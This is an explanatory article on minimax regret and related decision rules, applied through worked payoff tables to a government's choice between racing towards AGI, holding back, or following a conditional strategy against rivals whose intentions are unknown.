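# Minimax regret and robust decision methods for choosing an AI grand strategy

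## The decision problem and the rules for solving it

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing between options when the chooser cannot say how likely the relevant circumstances are. The chooser works out how far each option's result could fall short of the best result available, then takes the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule in 1951. It belongs to a family of methods that statisticians, economists and defence analysts developed for decisions without reliable forecasts.

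The choice of an AI strategy looks like such a decision. A government's grand strategy is its overall plan for using military, economic and diplomatic means to reach its long-term aims. Part of that plan now concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. A government can race towards AGI as fast as it can, accepting some loss of caution, or hold back in the hope that its rival does the same. The better course depends a good deal on what the rival wants, and the government has to spend money, pass laws and make diplomatic commitments before it finds out.

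### Rival types, options and payoffs

If the government holds back and the rival wants dominance, the rival pulls ahead, perhaps permanently. If the government races and the rival wants only to be safe, the rival responds by racing too, and both sides run the dangers of hurried development unnecessarily. Guarding against one of these mistakes increases exposure to the other, so advice to "be careful" does not help the government choose between them.

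A rival's type is what it would do in response to each of the government's choices, given its aims. Three types matter most:

| Rival type | If the government races | If the government holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance seeker | The rival races | The rival races |
| Security seeker | The rival races | The rival holds back |
| Passive rival | The rival holds back | The rival holds back |

In the middle column, a dominance seeker and a security seeker behave the same way towards a government that races, so a government that races from the start learns little about which of them it faces.

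Types are defined by how the rival responds because, unlike the rival's action, a type defined this way doesn't depend on what the government does, so it can serve as the fixed unknown in the problem. Listing cases by the rival's action can make racing look better than it is. Suppose a government would rather race if the rival races, to avoid falling behind, and would also rather race if the rival holds back, to get ahead. Racing then looks better in both cases. But against a security seeker the government can't race alone. It must choose between both sides racing and both holding back, and it may well prefer that both hold back.

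Decision theory describes such a problem in terms of options, states and payoffs. The options are the courses open to the chooser, here racing, holding back, or following a conditional strategy of holding back while checking on the rival and racing if the rival is found to race. The states are the possibilities for what the chooser doesn't know, here the three types of rival. The payoff is a number for how good the result of an option is in a given state.

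### Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

What the government lacks is a probability for each rival type, and there are several accounts of what that lack amounts to.

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Under risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records. A fire insurer cannot predict which houses will burn this year, but it can estimate how many will, and pooling thousands of houses removes most of its uncertainty. Under uncertainty, nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is "in a high degree unique". A contest for AGI fits that description well because there is no set of earlier AGI contests to compare it with.

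Knight's view partly undercuts the case for special rules for unmeasurable uncertainty, though. He wrote that when a person treats a single case as isolated, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. The person turns an opinion into something like odds and acts on it as they would on any other odds. Knight doubted that sensible people treat many decisions as isolated, since gains and losses tend to even out over a lifetime. He made an exception for decisions that put one's whole fortune or life at stake, and a national choice about AGI comes close to that.

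Forty years later Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, found that many people do not treat opinions as odds. He asked them to imagine two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed ratio. A bet pays $100 if the player draws the right colour. Most people preferred the known urn both when betting on red and when betting on black. The first preference suggests that they put the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn below one half, and the second suggests the same for black, but the two chances have to add up to one.

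Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that no set of probabilities, even an approximate one, can explain such choices. He put his questions largely to economists and statisticians, and several of them, including Savage, stood by their answers after thinking it over, even though the answers violated Savage's own axioms of rational choice. Ellsberg used the term "ambiguity" for situations in which the chooser has some information, but it is too sparse or vague to give her much confidence in one set of probabilities over another. A government is in roughly this position towards a rival. It learns something from speeches, budgets and intelligence reports, but far too little to assign probabilities as confidently as it could for a roll of dice.

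Deep uncertainty is the newest of the terms, and its users define it somewhat differently. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, treat it as a synonym for ambiguity and for Knight's uncertainty, in which the chooser can list the possible states but puts no probabilities on them. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it more broadly, as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model that describes how the system works, the probabilities, or the value to put on different outcomes. Kwakkel, Walker and Haasnoot (2016), in *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, also include disagreement over the system's boundaries.

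The broader definition suits AI better. People who agree about a rival's aims can still disagree about whether a six-month lead in AI will last, which is a dispute about the model. Even if they agree on that, they may weigh a lost lead against a shared accident differently. These disagreements limit all the rules below. Maximin and minimax regret do not require probabilities, but both require analysts to fill in a table of payoffs. Where the payoffs are in dispute, analysts have to try many tables. This is roughly the idea behind robust decision making (RDM), which Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) to examine strategies across a vast range of plausible futures.

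### The rules

Let w(c, s) denote the payoff of option c in state s, with higher numbers better. An option weakly dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Before applying any of the rules, the chooser can eliminate every weakly dominated option. Dominitz and Manski find near-consensus on this step but no consensus on what to do next. They quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that situations with a single best rule are "rare and uninteresting", since the best action usually changes with the state.

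The oldest approach is expected value, the average of an option's results, each weighted by its probability p(s):

choose the c that maximises Σ p(s) · w(c, s), summing over all states s

The probabilities may come from records or from the chooser's own judgement. When they come from judgement, the method is Bayesian decision theory, and the rule works the same way.

Abraham Wald, the statistician who founded modern statistical decision theory, studied a rule that needs no probabilities. Maximin looks at the worst result of each option and picks the option whose worst result is best:

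choose the c that maximises [ the minimum over s of w(c, s) ]

Savage set out minimax regret in a review of Wald's 1950 book, because he found it too pessimistic to look only at worst cases. His rule first converts payoffs into regrets. The regret of an option in a state is the gap between what it yields there and what the best option would have yielded there:

r(c, s) = [ the maximum over all options d of w(d, s) ] − w(c, s)

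choose the c that minimises [ the maximum over s of r(c, s) ]

"Regret" here is only the result of a subtraction, and the rule doesn't depend on anyone feeling sorry afterwards. An option can have a terrible result and zero regret if every other option would have done as badly or worse.

Satisficing asks for less. The chooser sets a threshold t and accepts any option that clears it:

accept any c for which w(c, s) ≥ t in every state s

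The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that people lack the computing and predictive power to optimise fully, so they rely on rough approximations. A looser version requires an option to clear the threshold in all but a few states. This is close to what analysts mean by a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well across a wide range of plausible futures even if it is not the best in any of them.

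Ellsberg offered a compromise for people who have a best estimate of the probabilities and do not fully trust it. For each option the chooser computes two figures: the expected value at the best estimate, and the lowest expected value under any probabilities that she considers reasonable. She then mixes them according to her confidence ρ, a number between 0 and 1:

choose the c that maximises ρ · (expected value at the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) · (lowest reasonable expected value)

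The rule reduces to ordinary expected value with full confidence, and to maximin with no confidence and every probability counted as reasonable. Ellsberg thought many people behave somewhere in between, acting as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their own estimate implies, though they do not expect it.

The rules also differ in how much information about payoffs they require. Maximin needs only a ranking of results from best to worst. Expected value and minimax regret add and subtract payoffs, so they also need the size of the differences between results. In AI strategy, it is fairly easy to say that losing a race to a dominance seeker is worse than joining a needless race with a security seeker, but much harder to say how much worse.

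### A worked example: the sea wall

A coastal town must decide whether to build a sea wall before it knows whether the next flood will be small or large. The figures below are the total cost of building and flood damage, so the "worst" result is the highest figure.

| Option | Cost, small flood | Cost, large flood | Regret, small flood | Regret, large flood | Largest regret | Expected cost at a 25% chance of a large flood |
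|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 10 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 32.5 |
| Low wall | 20 | 85 | 10 | 35 | 35 | 36.25 |
| High wall | 50 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |

No option dominates another, so the town needs a rule.

Maximin compares the worst costs, 100, 85 and 50, and picks the high wall.

To apply minimax regret, the town first finds the best it could do in each flood, which is 10 in a small flood, with no wall, and 50 in a large flood, with the high wall. Subtracting that figure from each option's result in the same flood gives the regrets in the table. Building nothing could leave the town 50 worse off than the best option, and the high wall could leave it 40 worse off, because the town would have spent 50 to avoid 10 of damage. The low wall is not the best option in either flood, but its regret is never more than 35, so it is the minimax regret choice.

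Calculating expected value requires a probability for each outcome. If the chance of a large flood is 25 per cent, the expected cost is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 100 = 32.5 with no wall, 36.25 with the low wall and 50 with the high wall. No wall has the lowest expected cost, so each of the three rules leads to a different choice.

Under satisficing, the acceptable options depend on the threshold. If the town can bear a cost of up to 90, both walls pass and it may build either. If the limit is 60, only the high wall passes. If it is 40, no option passes, and the town has to find another one or accept a higher cost.

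The option with the lowest expected cost depends on p, the chance of a large flood. The average costs are 10 + 90p with no wall, 20 + 65p with the low wall, and 50 with the high wall. No wall is cheapest when p is below 40 per cent, the low wall between 40 and about 46 per cent, and the high wall above that. An engineer who says 25 per cent but means somewhere between 10 and 35 can ignore the vagueness, because no wall is cheapest throughout that range. If the engineer means somewhere between 10 and 60, the vagueness matters, because each option is cheapest in part of that range.

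Ellsberg's compromise expresses the same point in terms of confidence. With 25 per cent as its best estimate and every probability from 0 to 1 counted as reasonable, the town should build nothing if its confidence in the estimate is above 0.8, the low wall if its confidence is between about 0.72 and 0.8, and the high wall if it is lower. Fairly modest doubts about the forecast can therefore move the town from no wall to the high one.

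The analysis so far assumes two possible floods. Dominitz and Manski stress that the list of states is itself a choice, and that the recommended action can change markedly with it. If the town leaves the large flood off its list, building nothing dominates both walls. Adding a state can matter just as much. The costs in the table can be read as building costs of 0, 20 and 50 plus flood damage. If the town adds a giant flood that does 300 of damage whatever it builds, the costs in that flood are 300, 320 and 350. Maximin now picks no wall, because the giant flood is the worst case for every option and a wall only adds to the cost. Minimax regret still picks the low wall, but a different added state can change its choice too. If the added flood instead breaches the low wall, so that the costs are 100, 120 and 50, the low wall's largest regret rises to 70, and the high wall then has the smallest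 maximum regret.

The same thing happens with rivals. An official who is sure that the rival seeks dominance has only one state on their list, as does a colleague who is sure that it seeks only security. Neither needs a decision rule, and a decision rule can't settle their disagreement. Dominitz and Manski call such unsupported confidence "incredible certitude", and a clash between two people who hold it "dueling certitudes". They object equally to the opposite fault, a list so long that it throws away information the chooser has. A rival that races only if the government holds back, and gives up when it meets competition, fits none of the three rival types listed here, so anyone who finds such a rival plausible has to add a row and work out the answers again.

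### Why the rules disagree

The town's rules all use the same costs. They part ways over the missing probability.

The expected value rule requires an estimate of the unknown probability. Its recommendation is only as good as that estimate, and estimates of 25 per cent and 45 per cent lead to choosing different walls.

Maximin judges each option by its worst state alone. Suppose the high wall cost 84 instead of 50 in either flood. Maximin would still pick it, since the low wall costs 85 in a large flood. The town would then pay 64 more in a small flood to save 1 in a large one. This is sensible only if the large flood is nearly certain, which nobody has claimed.

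Minimax regret also ignores how likely each flood is, but it accounts for the loss from a wrong guess in either direction. With the high wall at 84, it would still choose the low wall, whose largest regret would be only 10. Ignoring likelihood is a weakness because the rule would keep recommending the low wall even if good records showed that large floods happen once in a thousand years, unless the town removed the large flood from its list.

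The difficulty in satisficing is choosing the threshold. Whether the limit is set at 90 or 60 largely determines the decision, and that figure may be no easier to justify than a probability.

In AI strategy, the probability that the rival is of each type is unknown. Two advisers can agree on this and on every payoff, yet recommend opposite courses, because one wants to limit the worst result and the other wants to limit how far the choice could fall short of the best one. More information about the rival might settle their disagreement. Without it, they are arguing about how to act under ignorance, and Dominitz and Manski state explicitly that decision theory does not rank any of these rules as more intelligent than the others.

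## A regret table for racing, restraint and a conditional strategy

A government needs a table of payoffs to apply these rules to the choice between racing for AGI and holding back. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, provides most of that table. Its model has two countries, two options and four quantities.

### The one-shot model

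The two countries simultaneously choose either a baseline pace of development or an accelerated pace that takes effort away from reducing risks. Whatever they choose, exactly one of them then develops AGI. Holding back in this model means developing at the baseline pace rather than stopping.

The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff A. The other receives B, which is still positive because it can adopt the technology later. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the country that holds back still arrives first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country races, each bears the full cost c, even if the other holds back. This cost covers misuse, loss of control over the AGI and instability between great powers.

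The expected payoffs to a country are then:

| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Country races | (A + B)/2 − c | (1 − x)A + xB − c |
| Country holds back | xA + (1 − x)B − c | (A + B)/2 |

Suppose the rival holds back. By racing, the country raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and being first rather than second is worth A − B. The racing gain, before counting the shared cost, is therefore

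R = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The type of game in the one-shot model depends on whether R is larger than c. If it is, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. If R is smaller than c, they are in a coordination game, where each prefers to do what the other does. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are then both stable. Restraint is better for both countries, but each has to be sure that the other will hold back.

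Abraham and colleagues describe these as two possible worlds and leave open which is ours. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the contest is a trust dilemma, which is close to the coordination game. On their account, the beliefs that make a race attractive, chiefly that superintelligent AI would bring a decisive military advantage, also imply that racing raises the risks of great-power war and loss of control. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar view from a separate model in which holding back means building nothing. In that model, the chance of catastrophe needed to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. If it is nine times as bad, a 10 per cent chance is enough.

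### The repeated version

Countries can revise their AI plans from year to year, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds. In each round, AGI does not arrive with probability p, in which case the countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress and choose again. Each gets C if both held back and D if both raced. If only one raced, the racer gets F and the other gets E. When AGI arrives, the game ends with the one-shot payoffs.

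If each country has to fix its pace for good, mutual restraint is stable when

(R − c)(1 − p)/p < C − F

Restraint can therefore survive even when R exceeds c, if the interim returns from holding back together exceed those from racing alone by enough. This condition is hard to meet, because a country that races alone would presumably have better products to sell in the meantime, which would make C − F negative.

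Restraint is easier to sustain if the countries can respond to each other. Under a grim trigger, both hold back until one of them races, then both race permanently. If, for example, R is 20, c is 12, p is 0.9, and interim returns are the same at either pace, racing is the better choice in the one-shot game whatever the rival does. In the repeated game, a country that breaks the arrangement races alone for one round, in which AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving, so it gains 0.1 × 20 = 2. After that both countries race, and the country that broke the arrangement has brought the shared loss of 12 on itself. More generally, with equal interim returns, the arrangement holds whenever c exceeds (1 − p)R.

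Abraham and colleagues point out that such punishment works only if a country can detect that its rival is racing. In the example, detection takes a single round.

### Adding rival types to the model

In both versions, the two countries have the same payoffs and the same view of the risks, and both know this. The RAND report lists unequal payoffs, private information and differing perceptions among its topics for later work, but a government that does not know what its rival wants needs at least some of that work now.

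One way to build this table is to replace the known rival with the three rival types and add the conditional strategy as a third option. The types, the conditional strategy and all the numbers that follow are illustrative and do not come from the RAND report. With these types, the government must now move first, so that the rival can see what it does and respond.

Two of the types follow from the model's payoffs. A rival that thinks the shared cost exceeds the racing gain will race only if the government does, which makes it a security seeker. A rival that thinks the opposite will race whatever the government does, which makes it a dominance seeker, though it may have ordinary aims and simply think the danger is small. The passive rival is harder to explain, because in the model a country always does better by racing against a racer. Something outside the model, such as a chip shortage or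 opposition at home, has to hold it back.

Let A be 100, B be 20, x be 0.25 and c be 30. Then R is 0.25 × 80 = 20, which is less than c, so this is a coordination game. Each country expects 60 if both hold back and 30 if both race. If only one races, it expects 75 + 5 − 30 = 50 and the other expects 25 + 15 − 30 = 10.

The conditional strategy's payoffs also depend on the detection lag and the loss from checking. The detection lag L is the fraction of the contest that passes before the government finds out that the rival is racing and responds. Let L be 0.25 and the loss from checking be 2. Against a dominance seeker, the government spends a quarter of the contest behind and the rest racing on level terms, so it expects 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 30 = 25. Against the other two types, it holds back throughout and gets 60 − 2 = 58.

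Each cell below gives the payoff, with the regret in brackets.

| Option | Dominance seeker | Security seeker | Passive rival | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 30 (0) | 30 (30) | 50 (10) | 30 |
| Hold back | 10 (20) | 60 (0) | 60 (0) | 20 |
| Conditional strategy | 25 (5) | 58 (2) | 58 (2) | 5 |

The conditional strategy ranks first under minimax regret by a wide margin, and restraint ranks second. The conditional strategy's payoff of 25 against a dominance seeker leaves out the deduction for checking that the table applies elsewhere. Including it would lower that payoff to 23 and raise the strategy's largest regret from 5 to 7, but the ranking would stay the same.

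The list of options is as open to dispute as the list of rivals. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), includes sabotage as an option and finds that both sides sabotage each other in a one-shot game. Adding an option can also change how minimax regret ranks the existing ones. Adding the conditional strategy does not change the ranking here, because it is not the best option against any type of rival.

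Maximin picks racing because its worst result is 30, compared with 25 for the conditional strategy and 10 for restraint. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two agree only in special cases. They give very different results in this table.

Maximin would pick racing however large the shared cost became, because against a dominance seeker the government bears that cost whatever it does. If c rose to 300, the worst results would be −240 for racing, −260 for restraint and −245 for the conditional strategy, so racing would still be ahead. Racing is an odd choice for a rule that people adopt out of caution, since it is the only option that brings the shared cost against every type of rival.

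*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) accepts a version of that reasoning. It argues that a higher risk of catastrophe does not deter countries from racing, because a country that comes second has no control over AGI at all, so even a slim chance of controlling it is worth taking. The conclusion follows if the rival will race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), object that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the table, their objection applies in the security seeker's column, where the shared cost accounts for the whole difference between 30 and 60. Much of the disagreement is about which column the rival belongs in, and a better estimate of the danger from AGI would not settle it.

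### Where minimax regret switches from restraint to racing

The choice between racing and restraint does not depend on these particular numbers. The regrets can be worked out in symbols:

| Option | Dominance seeker | Security seeker | Passive rival | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | c | c − R (0 if negative) | c |
| Hold back | R | 0 | R − c (0 if negative) | R |

Against a dominance seeker, holding back lowers the government's chance of being first from 0.5 to x, a loss of R. Against a security seeker, both sides race or both hold back, so the chance of being first is 0.5 either way and racing only loses c. Against a passive rival, racing gains R and loses c. Regret against the passive rival is never the largest for either option, because c − R is smaller than c and R − c is smaller than R.

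Between these two options, minimax regret picks restraint exactly when R is below c. Abraham and colleagues divide their two worlds at the same point, but they do so by asking whether a country would gain by breaking a mutual restraint. Minimax regret instead compares the loss from letting a dominance seeker get ahead with the loss from provoking a security seeker.

The two lines coincide because the model assumes that a country gains as much from being ahead as it would lose from being behind, and that one racer does as much shared harm as two. If either assumption fails, the lines can differ.

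The RAND report mentions that two racers might be more dangerous than one. Suppose the shared cost, c, is 12 with one racer and 18 with two. A country still does better by racing whatever the rival does. It gets 68 rather than 60 if the rival holds back, and 42 rather than 28 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma. But the largest regret is now 18 for racing and 14 for restraint, so restraint is the minimax regret choice.

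Unequal positions can have the opposite effect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard because a frontrunner may be able to pause from a position of strength, while a laggard is tempted to cut corners. Suppose the frontrunner's chance of arriving first is 0.7 if both sides go at the same pace, 0.9 if it races alone and 0.3 if it alone holds back. If the shared cost c is again 30, racing alone would gain the frontrunner only 16 before that cost, so it has no reason to break a mutual restraint. But holding back against a dominance seeker would lose it 32, while provoking a security seeker by racing would lose it 30, so minimax regret narrowly favors racing. A leader with this much to lose may find restraint harder to justify than in the symmetric model.

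### A smaller shared cost

With c at 12 and everything else as before, R exceeds c and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The table becomes:

| Option | Dominance seeker | Security seeker | Passive rival | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 48 (0) | 48 (12) | 68 (0) | 12 |
| Hold back | 28 (20) | 60 (0) | 60 (8) | 20 |
| Conditional strategy | 43 (5) | 58 (2) | 58 (10) | 10 |

Racing now beats restraint, as the general result requires. The conditional strategy still has the smallest maximum regret, but only by a small margin. Its maximum regret now comes from failing to pull ahead of a passive rival, which would have been worth 10 more, rather than from being slow to catch a dominance seeker.

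The conditional strategy's regret is 22 − c, where c is the shared cost, so it grows as that cost shrinks. The largest regret of racing is c. The two are equal when c is 11, and below that minimax regret recommends racing, even if the government could detect a racing rival instantly. The conditional strategy is a good hedge when a race would be fairly dangerous, but its caution does more harm than good when the danger is slight.

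In this second table, a rival that also put the shared cost at 12 would race whatever the government did, so it could not be a security seeker. The security seeker belongs on the list only if the rival may fear a race more than the government does, or may value victory less.

### The probabilities that remain

The table does not need a probability for the rival's type, but it still depends on other probabilities, including x. The shared cost c is an expected harm, which combines the chance of a catastrophe with its size. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 300, three times the value of arriving first, then a c of 30 means that racing adds 10 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, and a c of 12 means that it adds 4. An analyst who thinks that racing adds only 1 point should set c at 3, and racing then minimizes maximum regret.

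The payoffs A and B are averages over uncertain results too, and L is a judgement about how quickly intelligence agencies would notice a race. So a government that doesn't guess its rival's intentions still has to estimate how dangerous a race would be, and that estimate may be just as contentious. An expected-value calculation would add only one more step, which is to work out how likely the rival must be to be a dominance seeker before racing has the higher expected value.

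Minimax regret depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* advises readers not to put much weight on the specific numbers in its payoff tables beyond the ranking, but a minimax regret comparison has to use those numbers. If mutual racing in the first table were worth 45 instead of 30, the four outcomes would keep the same order, but the largest regret would be 35 for restraint and 15 for racing, and the choice between them would reverse.

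### Which rivals are on the list

Leaving the security seeker out of the first table also reverses that choice. Racing's largest regret is then 10, against a passive rival, while restraint's is still 20.

An analyst who lists cases by the rival's action can make this omission without noticing, because "the rival races" is the same case as the dominance seeker, and "the rival holds back" is the same case as the passive rival.

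The largest regrets under different lists, with c at 30, are as follows:

| Rival types on the list | Race | Hold back | Conditional strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| No security seeker | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| No dominance seeker | 30 | 0 | 2 |
| No passive rival | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| All three, plus a rival that races only if the government holds back | 30 | 40 | 10 |

Against the extra rival in the last row, racing yields 50 and holding back yields 10, so restraint has a regret of 40 and falls behind racing. The conditional strategy yields 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 50 = 40, because the rival gives up once the government responds. Its regret in this row is 10, and its maximum regret is still the smallest of the three. The conditional strategy loses only when the list has no dominance seeker, and then by the 2 points that checking takes off its payoff. Its lead therefore depends much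 less on which rivals are listed than the choice between racing and restraint does.

Analysts in other fields have met the same problem. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, warn that planners who use minimax rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities may end up making a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, studied decisions about an amount, such as how much electricity generating capacity Britain should procure several years ahead, which was then decided by minimax regret. He proved that if the cost curves are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), two extreme scenarios determine the answer, and the others have no influence unless one of them becomes more extreme still. His proof does not cover racing and restraint, which are not amounts, but here too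 two scenarios determine the answer, the dominance seeker and the security seeker. Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025), in *CSNP*, a note for Britain's energy system operator, conclude that the rule's apparent objectivity is illusory.

Decision theory is little help in drawing up the list of states. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, acknowledge this and propose that, rather than simply including or excluding a state, the chooser give it a weight between 0 and 1 and multiply every regret in that state by the weight. Suppose the dominance seeker and the passive rival each have a weight of 1 and the security seeker a weight of w. Racing then has a weighted regret of 30w against the security seeker, compared with 20 for restraint against the dominance seeker. Restraint is better than racing only if w is above two thirds.

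Unlike probabilities, these weights need not add up to one, so a government can lower the weight on one type without raising it on another. It is less clear how to set them. Dent and colleagues had already objected to a similar weighting in energy planning, because setting the weights takes as much subjective judgement as setting probabilities and no theory of probability leads to the rule that uses them. Dominitz and Manski themselves leave open whether decision makers will find the idea useful. In the first table, at least, a government that has the conditional strategy available does not need to decide how much weight to give the security seeker if the other two weights are 1, because the conditional strategy has the smallest maximum regret whatever that weight is.

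### How a longer detection lag erodes the conditional strategy

The advantage of the conditional strategy depends on detecting a dominance seeker in time. The strategy's regret against a dominance seeker is L × R, or 20L with these numbers.

| Detection lag L | Conditional strategy's largest regret, c = 30 | Conditional strategy's largest regret, c = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 10 |
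| 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |

When c is 30, restraint has a maximum regret of 20, which is lower than racing's. The conditional strategy does better than restraint until L reaches 1, when the government never finds out in time and has in effect chosen restraint with the checking cost added. When c is 12, racing has the lower maximum regret, at 12, and the conditional strategy does worse than racing once L passes 0.6. If the checking cost also applied when facing a dominance seeker, these limits would fall to 0.9 and 0.5.

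The figure of 0.6 is c/R, and it also determines whether the rival gains by cheating. Suppose the rival has the same payoffs as the government and is considering racing in secret during mutual restraint. If interim returns are equal, it gains L × R from the period before the government finds out, then bears c once both sides race. The rival therefore gains by cheating if L exceeds c/R. With c at 12, detection slow enough to make the conditional strategy worse than racing is also slow enough to tempt a rival that would otherwise have held back. In the repeated game, with a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, L passes 0.6 after nine rounds of undetected racing. With c at 30, a rival with these payoffs would gain nothing by cheating even if the government never found out.

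The calculation favors the conditional strategy by treating every part of the contest as equally important, so that missing a quarter of the time means a loss of a quarter of R. If an early lead compounds, for instance because AI systems speed up the development of their successors, the first quarter could decide much more than a quarter of the result.

The calculation also assumes that the government never mistakes a security seeker for a racer. A government that makes this mistake starts to race, the security seeker follows, and the payoff falls from 60 to 30. A 10 per cent chance of a false alarm at the start of the contest raises the conditional strategy's regret against a security seeker from 2 to 5, and a 60 per cent chance raises it to 20, which is no better than plain restraint. A government can usually shorten its detection lag by acting on weaker evidence, but this causes more false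 alarms.

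## Objections to minimax regret and the replies

In 1954, within three years of Savage's proposal, the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that minimax regret can violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not reverse the ranking of the existing ones. His objection applies to the choice between racing and restraint.

### How sabotage changes the ranking

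Suppose the government adds a fourth option, sabotaging the rival's AI programme. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe deterrence based on this threat. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* instead proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Assume sabotage yields 45 against a dominance seeker, because it slows a rival that would have raced anyway. It yields 0 against a security seeker, because it starts a conflict with a rival that would have held back, and 20 against a passive rival. The shared cost is 30, as in the first regret table, and regrets are again in brackets.

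| Option | Dominance seeker | Security seeker | Passive rival | Largest regret without sabotage on the list | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 30 (15) | 30 (30) | 50 (10) | 30 | 30 |
| Hold back | 10 (35) | 60 (0) | 60 (0) | 20 | 35 |
| Conditional strategy | 25 (20) | 58 (2) | 58 (2) | 5 | 20 |
| Sabotage | 45 (0) | 0 (60) | 20 (40) | – | 60 |

Adding sabotage to the list changes how minimax regret ranks the other options, even though the rule would never select sabotage, whose largest regret is 60. Sabotage is the best option against a dominance seeker, so regret in that column is now measured from 45 instead of 30. Restraint's largest regret rises from 20 to 35, while racing's stays at 30, the loss from provoking a security seeker. A government choosing between those two would therefore hold back if it had never thought of sabotage, but race if it had considered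 sabotage and rejected it. The conditional strategy still comes first, but by 10 points instead of 15.

The reversal depends on how well sabotage would work. Restraint ranks below racing if sabotage yields more than 40 against a dominance seeker, and the conditional strategy does too if it yields more than 55. Two officials who both refuse to contemplate sabotage may therefore disagree about racing only because they disagree about how well sabotage would have worked.

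Anderson and Zachary proved more generally that any option that is best in at least one state can become the minimax regret choice if someone adds a new option with suitable payoffs. Among the original options, racing is best against a dominance seeker and restraint is best against the other two types, so an adviser could get either one recommended by adding such an option. The proof does not cover the conditional strategy, which is not best against any type.

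Their result also fails for a version of the rule that measures shortfalls from the median option instead of the best one, because a single extreme option moves a median only slightly. Here, though, that slight movement is enough to reverse the ranking. Without sabotage on the list, the largest shortfall from the median is 28 for racing and 15 for restraint, so the rule favors restraint. With sabotage on the list, the figures are 14 and 17.5, so it favors racing.

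### Whether menu dependence is a fault

Charles Manski, one of the rule's main defenders, does not dispute the violation. In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) he cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1993 that obeying such a principle is not in itself a sound basis for judging a decision rule. Manski agrees, and defends minimax regret on the ground that maximum regret measures how much the chooser could lose by not knowing the true state. An option with a small maximum regret is close to the best available in every state.

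Dominitz and Manski add that statisticians already use maximum regret under another name. Suppose a forecaster's penalty is the square of the error. Even the best possible forecast, the true average, incurs some penalty because individual outcomes vary. The forecaster's regret is the penalty beyond that amount, and its average is the mean squared error of the forecast as an estimate of the true average. Anyone who judges a forecasting method by its largest mean squared error is therefore judging it by its maximum regret.

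On this view, restraint's regret ought to rise from 20 to 35, because a government that could have stopped a dominance seeker by sabotage but held back has missed more than one that had no means of sabotage. The government can also use sabotage selectively, by holding back at first, checking on the rival, and sabotaging only if it finds the rival racing. If a quarter of the contest passes before the switch, as before, this option yields 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 45 = 36.25 against a dominance seeker and 58 against the other types. Its largest regret is 8.75, the smallest on the list. But a false alarm would do more damage than before, because sabotaging a security seeker yields 0, while racing against one yields 30.

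The defence works only if the government could choose every option on the list. An infeasible option changes the regrets just as much as a feasible one, and Manski's argument gives no reason to care how far a choice falls short of something the government could never have done.

Learning of a new option can also change the government's view of its rival. Spies who report that they can disable the rival's data centres have probably learned how much computing power it has. Chernoff's objection does not apply if the government changes course because of that evidence.

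### Axioms that conflict

In *Games Against Nature*, a 1951 study for RAND published in a 1954 collection, the mathematician Milnor compared decision rules by their axioms, the conditions that a reasonable rule might have to satisfy. Some of the axioms are older. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces those that the economist Leonid Hurwicz used in 1951 to a discussion paper by Chernoff.

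Many of the axioms are uncontroversial, such as the requirement that relabelling the options make no difference. The table below lists the controversial ones. "Equal odds" is the old rule of treating every state as equally likely and choosing the option with the highest average payoff.

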